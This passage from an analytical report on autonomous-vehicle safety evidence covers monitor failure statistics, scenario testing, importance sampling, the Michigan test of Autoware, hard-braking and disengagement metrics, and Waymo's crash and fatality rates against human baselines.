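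In one numerical case, the assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that the monitor makes at most 1.09 mistakes per 10 billion decisions, and assumes that neither type of mistake can be rarer than one per quadrillion. After the monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a mistake, the assessor is 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below a certain limit. Then the monitor makes one mistake. Restoring the 95 percent confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the log doesn't show the type of mistake, but about 10 trillion if it does. At an assumed ten decisions a second, a car would need about 280 million hours to make 10 trillion decisions.

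One death had its effect in the first example for a similar reason. If the assessor knows the failure was a false negative, they have to consider that a good monitor's few mistakes might nearly all be false positives, with false negatives as rare as the floor allows. The observed failure would then be almost impossible for a good monitor, so it counts heavily against this one. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred compares it with the total rate of mistakes, and one mistake in 900 billion decisions looks unremarkable. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never makes one of the two types of mistake, a single failure of known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of correct decisions restores it.

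The thousandfold gap arises in an extreme case. After 900 billion clean decisions, the limit the assessor is defending is less than 1 percent above the engineering goal, so removing a small amount of doubt takes an enormous amount of evidence. After 69 million clean decisions, when the limit is a hundred times looser, the same formulas give two answers within about 5 percent of each other. If the monitor has never failed, the missing types make no difference. The result matters most for a company that makes a very ambitious claim, has a failure, and wants to re-establish the claim by accumulating more clean decisions.

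Salako and Muhammad also give a safe way to use incomplete logs. The assessor calculates the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and keeps the lowest. With two failures of unknown type, the combinations are two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. The data may support no claim, in which case the company has to classify its failures. A favourable result applies only to the monitor, not to the whole car, because Salako and Muhammad don't convert mistakes per decision into crashes per mile. It also holds only until the next significant update.

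## Scenario tests, simulation and near misses

Conservative Bayesian inference shortens a road test only if the assessor can justify some confidence beforehand. Much of the evidence for that confidence comes from scenario-based testing, in which engineers set up selected traffic situations on a track or in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Engineers also count events that are milder and more common than crashes, such as hard braking. Both methods produce data quickly, but the data are hard to convert into a rate of crashes or deaths.

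### From a description to a test case

Engineers describe a scenario at up to four levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "a car cuts in ahead". An abstract scenario puts the same description in a form that a computer can read. A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 10 metres per second. A concrete scenario fixes every value, such as a gap of 12 metres and a difference of 4 metres per second, so engineers can run it as a test. Each added parameter multiplies the number of possible tests, so a logical scenario with ten parameters and ten values for each has ten billion concrete versions.

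Scenario descriptions come from crash reports, expert knowledge and recordings of everyday traffic. Several organisations keep databases of them, and Op den Camp and de Gelder describe European projects that let users search these databases from one place. They recommend testing common situations as well as difficult ones, because difficult ones alone don't show how a system performs across its operational design domain. Under the United Nations' test method, manufacturers combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and authorities add an audit and monitoring after release. Simulation can cover the most cases, while the track and road tests help check the simulator.

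### Why coverage is not residual risk

Testers often decide when to stop by measuring coverage, the share of listed situations or parameter ranges that they have tested. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* criticises this practice, partly because the divisions between ranges are arbitrary. If testers divide the gap to a car cutting in into 5-metre bands and run one test in each, they have 100 percent coverage, but with 1-metre bands the same tests cover 20 percent.

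The larger problem is that coverage doesn't show how often the car will fail on the road. That depends on how common each situation is. The probability of failure per scenario is

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

where $w_i$ is the share of road situations that belong to type $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the chance that the car fails in one of them. A failure can be a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor chooses. The result $\theta$ is a measure of residual risk, the risk that remains after testing and correction.

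Suppose a car has 101 faults. A hundred of them each affect a different rare situation, which makes up one in 100 million of the situations on the road, and the car always fails there. The last fault affects left turns across oncoming traffic. These make up one situation in 50, and the car fails in one turn out of 1,000. The total is

$$\theta = 100 \times 10^{-8} + 0.02 \times 0.001 = 0.000021$$

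or 21 failures per million situations. Fixing all hundred rare faults removes one of the 21. Fixing the left turns removes the other 20.

A test suite that ran each of the 101 situations once would give the opposite impression. Before any repairs, the car would fail a hundred tests and almost certainly pass the left turn. After engineers fixed the hundred rare faults, it would probably pass every test, even though 95 percent of its original risk would remain.

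Real software can have a similar mix of faults. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* cites a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A thousand such bugs would cause as many failures as a single bug that causes one every five years.

Ordinary driving finds common faults efficiently because cars encounter them often, while scenario tests are better at finding faults in rare situations. For example, if testers divide 1,000 tests equally among 50 types of situation, each type gets 20. If one type contains a fault that appears in 1 percent of its concrete versions, those 20 tests have an 18 percent chance of finding it. A random sample of 1,000 situations from the road has only a 1 percent chance if that type makes up 0.1 percent of traffic,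 but an 86 percent chance if it makes up 20 percent. Testers rarely know beforehand whether the fault they are looking for occurs in common or rare situations.

### Importance sampling

If testers know how common each situation is, they can stage the dangerous ones far more often and correct for this afterwards. The technique is called importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate from $n$ runs is

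$$\hat{P}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the weight of the run. A crash in a situation that the test made a thousand times more common counts as a thousandth of a crash.

The car in the earlier cut-in example meets one aggressive cut-in per 100,000 miles and crashes in a tenth of them, or once per million miles. In a simulator, each run covers one mile, and half of the runs include an aggressive cut-in. In 1,000 runs the car meets about 500 cut-ins and crashes about 50 times. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is

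$$\frac{50 \times 0.00002}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

crashes per mile, which is correct. Without importance sampling, the simulator would have to run for 50 million miles to produce 50 crashes.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions. This requires every situation in which the car could crash to have some chance of appearing in the test, because no weight can correct for a situation that never appears. Even then, an estimate from simulation is unbiased for real roads only if simulated traffic produces each situation as often as real traffic does and the car crashes in the same situations as it would on the road.

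Running an unrealistic simulator more times therefore makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. If real drivers cut in aggressively once per 20,000 miles instead of the assumed once per 100,000, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the car avoids crashes in simulation that it would have on the road.

### Checking a simulator against the road

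*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* proposes a way to check whether a simulator's results match road tests. In its example, which uses invented numbers, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25 percent). The testers want to be 95 percent confident that the road and simulated near-miss rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. They calculate only 83 percent confidence, so the simulator fails. After they improve it, the simulator produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9 percent) and narrowly passes.

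They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a confidence interval of 2.7 to 3.0 percent for the near-miss rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation inside the simulator. The check allowed the simulated rate to differ from the rate on the road by up to 2 percentage points, so a more cautious conclusion would be that the car has near misses in roughly 1 to 5 percent of scenarios.

The check is possible because near misses are common in the example. A reasonably safe car would probably have no crashes in 500 road scenarios, and a simulator in which nothing ever crashed would match that record perfectly. Similar failure rates can also come from very different failures. Trust in a simulator must therefore rest partly on other evidence, such as the quality of its physical models, and there is no settled way to combine this evidence with the statistics.

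### The University of Michigan's two-part test

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan propose a behavioural safety test for independent testers that combines scenario tests with importance sampling. They published the method in October 2026, with results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 driving system. The testers treat the vehicle as a black box, so a company doesn't have to explain how its software works. The trial covered city driving at up to 30 miles per hour, in daylight and sunny or cloudy weather.

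The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test for people. It covers 14 skills, such as following another car and turning right. These skills relate to crash types that made up 63 percent of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021.

To choose test cases for cut-ins, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset. They calculated how hard the vehicle would have to brake in each possible case and compared this with the braking of human drivers. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than in 99 percent of the human examples. They left out trivial cases and cases that no human driver could handle, and chose more cases from the high-risk range than from the easier ones. They ended up with 783 cases across the 14 skills.

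The vehicle attempts each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the skill. A vehicle has to pass every skill to pass the test. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware had 6 of the 14 skills. It dealt without collisions with cut-ins, a car ahead, vehicles drifting over from the next lane, people on a crosswalk, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It failed the other eight:

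| Skill | Test cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a person crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 99 | 56% |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 72 | 3% |
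| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

The pass rule treats a skill with collisions in 3 percent of runs the same as one with collisions in 79 percent. It is also very strict. Over three attempts at each of 783 cases, or 2,349 runs, a vehicle that crashed in one run out of 1,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of failing. Whether such a vehicle is dangerous depends on how often the hard cases occur in traffic, which this part of the test deliberately leaves out.

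A system can also pass a scenario test while driving poorly. Autoware reacted far too cautiously in 79 percent of the cut-in runs, and such reactions could lead to a crash with a car behind. It never hit a vehicle drifting over from the next lane, but in half of the drifting runs it kept too small a margin as the vehicles approached each other.

Liu and colleagues attach a 95 percent confidence level to a pass. They assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and in the cut-in example they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The 95 percent figure therefore depends on an assumption about untested cases, and it cannot serve as a confidence level for a crash rate. In the second part of the test, Autoware got stuck in a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. Such a fault can lie between two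 passed cases, which is a reason to doubt the assumption.

### A simulated crash rate

The second part, the Driving Intelligence Test, measures a crash rate. The vehicle drives laps of a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test track, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. The other drivers behave like people in recorded traffic and make similar mistakes. At every step of the simulation, each has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the mix of real ones.

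They then used importance sampling to make dangerous manoeuvres more common. At each step, the software takes every manoeuvre a nearby vehicle might make and multiplies its natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash with the test vehicle. It adds up these products for each vehicle, then raises the probability of dangerous manoeuvres by the vehicle with the highest total, while the others drive normally. The weight for the whole lap is the product of the ratios $p/q$ at every step.

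Since the testers can't inspect the vehicle's driving system, they estimate the chance of a crash using a model of a human driver instead. This directs the test towards situations that are hard for people. If an autonomous vehicle has a fault that no person would have, the test may produce the situations that trigger it hardly more often than ordinary simulation does.

Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps, which took around 936 hours on cloud servers. Its estimated crash rate was one every 332 miles (3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile). The average human driver in Michigan crashes about once every 333,000 miles (3.00 × 10⁻⁶ per mile), so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times as high.

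To check the simulator, Liu and colleagues measured how often the simulated human drivers crashed. The result was 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, 2 percent below the real rate. The rates agree partly because they had tuned the drivers' errors to crash data. Since the check covered only human drivers, it doesn't show that people would behave the same way around an autonomous vehicle, or that the simulated vehicle would detect what a real one detects. The testers gave Autoware the exact positions of all other road users, so it might well have crashed more often with real sensors.

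Such errors are too small to explain a thousandfold difference, so it is safe to conclude that this version of Autoware drove much worse than people. But Autoware is mainly a research platform, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

The result is also weak evidence on whether importance sampling works for a vehicle that rarely crashes. Autoware crashed so often that ordinary simulation would have produced a hundred crashes in about 33,000 miles. A robotaxi that crashed once per million miles would need 100 million simulated miles to produce the same number, and the method needs to be tested on vehicles with crash rates that low.

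The test was useful for finding faults. After Liu and colleagues reported the roundabout problem, Autoware's developers fixed it. Autoware also did not yield its right of way when aggressive drivers entered a roundabout, which led to several crashes. It also stopped in the middle of a junction, on a green light, for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights.

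The tests on the physical track were small. A Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, passed all ten cases, five with a left-turning dummy car and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Ten passes are weak evidence, since a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have a 6 percent chance of passing all ten. A Lincoln with Autoware then drove several laps of the real track among virtual cars. It crashed there too, for example when a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln didn't brake hard enough.

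### What the Michigan test would need to become a benchmark

The Michigan test comes closer to a benchmark than crash ratings or leaderboards do, because its second part estimates crashes per mile. Testers can also repeat it after every software update, whereas results from road miles may become outdated. However, Liu and colleagues compare the result with average human driving without setting a threshold for how much better a vehicle must be.

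The most convincing check of a simulator would be to test the software of fleets whose crash rates on real roads are already known. If the simulator predicted those rates for several companies and ranked the companies correctly, regulators would have reason to trust its prediction for a new one. Companies would have to hand over software that can run in the simulator. For systems that drive directly from camera images, the simulator would also have to produce realistic images, and Liu and colleagues have so far only suggested tools for this. They regard the difference between simulation and reality as one of the biggest challenges, especially in how human drivers behave over long periods.

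A benchmark for Phoenix would need traffic and crash data from Phoenix, and one that included night driving or snow would need data for those conditions. Any benchmark would also have to account for deaths. The Michigan test sorts crashes into four levels by the difference in speed at impact, but the top level covers everything above 15 miles per hour, so it doesn't separate fatal crashes from survivable ones. The test's 14 skills include only one check of traffic law, at a traffic light, and the test leaves out the effect on congestion.

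Companies might also learn to pass the test without making their vehicles safer. Randomly chosen traffic on each lap prevents developers from memorising the situations, but the simulator is open-source, and software could become very good at handling its particular simulated drivers. An independent body would probably have to keep part of the test secret and regularly compare the results with crashes on the road.

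### Near misses and hard braking

Testers can avoid the problems of simulation by counting near misses, or conflicts, on real roads, where they are more common than crashes. In the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who recorded conflicts between road users by hand. Sensors now do much of this recording. One common measure is time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. If a car is 20 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. Another is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there.

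Near misses, like minor crashes, are an uncertain guide to deaths because the ratio of deaths to near misses may differ between an autonomous fleet and human drivers. Suppose human drivers have 200 near misses per million miles, and one death for every 20,000 near misses. If an autonomous fleet has only 100 near misses per million miles but one death for every 10,000 near misses, perhaps because more of them involve pedestrians, both groups have one death per 100 million miles, even though the fleet looks twice as safe when judged by near misses. Researchers can predict the fleet's deaths from its near misses only if they know its own ratio of deaths to near misses, or have good reason to think that it matches the human one.

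*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two conditions from earlier research on distracted drivers. Near misses and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Researchers can test the correlation statistically, but they need to investigate crashes in detail to judge the causes.

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tested whether hard braking correlates with crashes. They used braking data from cars connected to Android Auto and ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking was much easier to observe than crashes, appearing on 18 times as many stretches of road. After they adjusted for road type, ramps and other features, stretches with more hard braking also had more crashes in both states. On one short stretch of California freeway between two ramps, drivers braked hard over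 70 times as often as the state's freeway average, and there were more than 80 crashes in ten years.

The relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient for hard braking was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, stretches with twice as much hard braking had about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1 percent more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but the California data cover about 100,000 stretches of road, and a sample that large can make even a tiny effect significant. Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable proxy for crash risk, which seems too strong for California. Nobody could use one state's coefficient to predict crashes in the other.

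The study also compares places rather than drivers. It shows that roads where people brake hard more often tend to be more dangerous, which is useful for redesigning a junction. It doesn't show that drivers who brake hard more often are more dangerous than others on the same road, or that the relationship holds when software is driving. It also doesn't show a link with deaths, because the crashes include minor ones.

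A hard stop by an autonomous vehicle can be an excellent response to a child running into the road or a mistake caused by a shadow. If regulators judged companies by the number of hard stops, engineers could reduce that number by making the car slower to brake, but the car might then hit more people. A count of small gaps or short times to collision would be harder to manipulate in this way, but the measurements would usually come from the company's own sensors, and a car that failed to detect a cyclist would not record passing too close.

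California's reporting rules for hard braking show how the definition determines which events are counted. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, now requires reports of braking that slows a vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed an earlier draft to avoid "over-reporting of benign safety maneuvers", which might mislead the public. It chose faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, where hard braking doesn't have to be reported.

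The DMV also dropped a requirement for companies to describe what contributed to each braking event, because it would have been too burdensome. Companies still report which object the vehicle was braking for. That may help distinguish braking for a child from braking for a shadow, but only if the software identified the object correctly.

### Disengagements

For about a decade, the best-known public data on autonomous vehicles came from California's disengagement reports. A disengagement is when a safety driver or the system itself ends automated driving. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, companies had to count a disengagement if they detected a failure of the technology or if safe operation required one. The last annual reports covered more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle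 Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

People often used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement, although the DMV says they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports excluded simulation, testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which cover regular service. A company's most mature vehicles could therefore disappear from the figures as soon as they went into service.

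A ranking also rewards the wrong behaviour. Two companies with identical software could give their safety drivers different instructions. Drivers at the first company, told to take over at the first sign of trouble, might do so every 1,000 miles, while drivers at the second, told to wait until a crash looks likely, might do so every 50,000 miles. The second company would look 50 times better, though its software is no safer and its test drives are more dangerous. A company can also improve its figure by testing on quiet roads.

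Predicting crashes from disengagements would require working out what would have happened without each takeover. Engineers can simulate this, but the result depends on how the simulated road users behave. Safety drivers at every company would also have to follow similar rules for taking over, and the test routes would have to resemble those in later service. Even with a perfect count of the crashes that drivers prevented, estimating deaths would require a ratio of deaths to crashes.

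Disengagement trends within one company are easier to interpret than comparisons between companies, but they have problems too. Jäger and colleagues analysed disengagements of Waymo cars that entered testing between April 2019 and November 2022. Those that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies became more frequent at first, then clearly less frequent after about six months. A standard reliability growth model fitted this pattern too poorly to be used for forecasts. Disengagements caused by perception errors, such as a sensor failing to detect an object correctly, did not

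 decline in the same way. After about 100 days their rate was almost constant over time, and it rose in cars with more than 18,000 miles. Combining both causes in a single total could have hidden this difference. Jäger and colleagues also did not know each car's software version, so they could not tell which updates had helped.

The DMV ended disengagement reporting in new rules that took effect in April 2026. It accepted the industry's argument that many disengagements happen for routine reasons and have little to do with safety. Companies that test with a safety driver now report only takeovers in response to a system failure, which the DMV describes as a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. Companies that test without one report immobilised vehicles instead.

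The argument is sound, although the companies that made it also benefit from reporting less. The new definition is also unclear about software that works as designed but makes a bad decision. If the safety driver then has to prevent a crash, a company might decide that there was no malfunction to report. The Michigan test, in which Autoware did not yield when it had the right of way, would be such a case. The old rule counted a takeover for safe operation whether or not anything had malfunctioned.

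Reports of immobilised vehicles at least capture events that crash statistics miss, such as a car stopped in front of a fire engine. Companies must still file them once they begin regular service, but not reports of hard braking. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists braking events for testing permits only, while companies with deployment permits report collisions, mileage, immobilised vehicles and some system failures. The fleets with enough miles to test whether hard braking predicts their crashes therefore don't have to report it.

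## What the road record of driverless cars shows

Once a fleet has driven far enough, researchers can count its crashes instead of using near misses and disengagements as substitutes. So far only Waymo has both driven that far and published its mileage in usable detail.

Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, the latest data available in late November. The total was 127 million in September 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The record therefore averages over many software versions, but more than half the miles come from recent ones.

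### Waymo's crash rates

Over this distance, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That is 82 percent lower than Waymo's baseline of 3.77 for human drivers, which is adjusted for where its cars drive. The rate of crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle was also 82 percent lower, at 0.29 compared with 1.61. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95 percent lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.21. These figures count crashes regardless of who caused them.

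The table shows counts calculated from Waymo's rates and percentages. The expected number is the count human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Waymo's baseline.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious or fatal crashes (expected) | Injury crashes (expected) | Difference in injury crashes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 (10) | 52 (180) | −71% | −62 to −78% |
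| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 (33) | 55 (553) | −90% | −87 to −93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 (10) | 58 (167) | −65% | −55 to −74% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 (4) | 11 (68) | −84% | −71 to −92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 (2) | 7 (56) | −87% | −74 to −95% |
| All five | 271.3 | 3 (58) | 183 (1,024) | −82% | −79 to −85% |

For serious or fatal crashes in all five areas, the interval runs from 85 to 99 percent fewer than the human baseline. These intervals treat the baseline as exactly known, so they account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the baseline.

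An error in the human baselines could matter, because they account for most of the difference in percentages between cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles in every city, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco has 30 percent of the miles but 54 percent of the expected injury crashes. Excluding it, Waymo's cars had 73 percent fewer injury crashes than expected. Including San Francisco but removing the correction for human crashes missing from police records gives a reduction of 74 percent. With both changes, the reduction is still 60 percent. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places, but the figure of 82 percent is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

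Waymo also had limited room to choose a flattering baseline afterwards. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues published the original baseline in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023), when the fleet had driven only about 10 million driverless miles. The company has since added Atlanta to the baseline, along with the adjustment for the districts where its cars drive.

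### Serious injuries and types of crash

The figure for serious crashes is based on only three cases. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if it obtains a police report that records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it marks the others as unknown. Even if the true number were six, the difference from the baseline would still be 90 percent.

The previous update, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles through March and implied about three serious crashes, compared with 50 expected for human drivers. The count therefore didn't rise over the next 50 million miles or so, in which human drivers would have had about eight. This could be chance, since at Waymo's earlier rate about half of all quarters would pass without a serious crash, but some police reports may also have been missing.

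Since June, Waymo has told NHTSA of at least three more crashes with alleged serious injuries in the five areas. In Los Angeles in July, a car struck a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*). In September, also in Los Angeles, a speeding SUV crossed three lanes and hit a Waymo head-on (The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In Atlanta in October, according to The Machine Record, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a stopped Waymo. An injury that a company reports as serious may not meet the police definition, so these three crashes may never enter Waymo's count. Still, the whole earlier record has only three, so another three reported in about four months is a reason not to read too much into that figure.

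Waymo's advantage varies widely by crash type. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against 404 expected. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes against 72 expected, 7 with pedestrians against 93, 9 with cyclists against 65, and 8 with motorcyclists against 43. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

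Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, including 24 at a stop sign or traffic light. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. The review relies on Waymo's own descriptions, but Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a similar pattern in older data. They judged Waymo's car the main contributor in 5 of 64 driverless crashes and possibly the main contributor in another 5.

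People apparently don't run into the back of Waymo's cars more often than into each other, although a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly might cause such crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than into the back of human-driven ones, but this result is based on 13 crashes and its confidence interval just includes zero difference. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did.

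The IIHS study also raised the problem that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is in its car, and that the reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a good answer to doubts about the size of the effect. On the related worry about extra traffic, Waymo mistakenly understates its case by claiming that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes. If robotaxis have a fifth of the human crash rate, they would need to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replace. But a robotaxi that takes passengers from a bus replaces almost no driving, so those trips can add crashes at any mileage.

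### Earlier studies and insurance claims

The latest figures extend a peer-reviewed 2025 study by Waymo's researchers, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues sorted crashes into 11 types and compared each with human crashes on the same types of road in the same places. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results: 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 96 percent fewer at intersections and 92 percent fewer with pedestrians. The later updates use the same peer-reviewed method, but their figures have not been peer reviewed.

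Waymo and Swiss Re's first study of insurance claims covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. The absence of injury claims was weak evidence over so few miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises the second study, which covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

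The second study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars still had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims. These figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars, so better equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. The claims studies are useful mainly because their errors differ from those in police data, but Waymo staff helped write them, so they are not independent of the company.

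### Two results for San Francisco

Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS study found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes there. Much of the gap disappears when both figures refer to injuries:

| Source | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, through 2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
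| Waymo, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

The IIHS result is based on about five Waymo crashes in 16 million miles. Because there were so few, its 95 percent interval is wide, from roughly 43 to 92 percent fewer crashes, and includes Waymo's figure.

The underlying rates differ much more than the percentages do. Waymo's rate for its own cars is twice the one calculated by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, because Waymo includes alleged injuries in crashes that the IIHS researchers thought nobody would have reported to the police. The researchers also kept crashes of unknown severity in a separate category, while Waymo counts them if the description mentions an injury.

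The two human rates differ by a factor of five. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's human rate would fall from 6.71 to 4.56. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the wider area that the IIHS baseline covers. The comparison least favourable to Waymo sets its broad count of its own crashes against the lower IIHS human rate, and it shows 47 percent fewer injury crashes for Waymo. This is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries, while the IIHS rate leaves many of them out.

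Waymo's figure also covers 18 more months and five times as many miles in the area. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes in San Francisco fell from 2.44 per million miles in 2023 to 1.41 in 2024, so some of the gap may reflect real improvement.

### Deaths

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. The first happened in San Francisco on January 19, 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when an SUV hit them at high speed. The six-car pile-up killed one person and injured five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.

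The second was in Tempe, in the Phoenix area, in September 2025. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an empty Waymo was slowing to turn into a car park and yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit its rear corner, and the rider fell into the next lane, where a passing car struck him and drove away. *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (Ardary, 2026) reports that an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo in August 2026.

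In all three cases another driver or rider started the collision. But the human baseline also includes drivers who were hit by someone else, so a fair comparison has to count these crashes. The Dallas death happened after June 2026 and outside the five areas, which leaves two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles.

The IIHS study provides a roughly matched human rate. On surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. At this rate, the expected number for Waymo's mileage is

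$$271.3 \times 10^{6} \times \frac{4{,}895}{222 \times 10^{9}} \approx 6.0$$

Two fatal crashes instead of the six expected at the human rate is a reduction of about 67 percent. Waymo's observed rate is 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.09 to 2.7, which includes the human rate of 2.2. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 6 percent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes over this distance. If a third fatal crash has gone unnoticed, the relevant figure is the chance of three or fewer, which is 15 percent.

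The record doesn't yet show at the usual level of confidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, although it suggests they are. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. The result is close enough to depend on the human baseline. If the right human rate were a little over 20 percent higher, for example because Waymo's cars drive in more dangerous districts, the confidence interval would exclude it. One more fatal crash would move the result about as far in the other direction. With two fatal crashes, a fleet needs about 285 million miles to show a rate below 2.2 with one-sided 95 percent confidence, and with three it needs about 351 million.

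The reduction in deaths is probably smaller than the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, perhaps because a robotaxi can do little about a speeding driver who approaches from behind. If deaths had also fallen by 95 percent, Waymo would be expected to have had about 0.3 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or more would be only 4 percent. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are a reason to expect fewer deaths, but Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only robotaxis have.

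In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (January 2026), the journalist David Zipper doubted that anyone knew the answer. His doubt is still justified for deaths, but the evidence on injury crashes involving Waymo's cars is now too strong to say that nobody knows.

### Other companies

No such comparison is possible for Waymo's American competitors, because no national rule requires them to report mileage.

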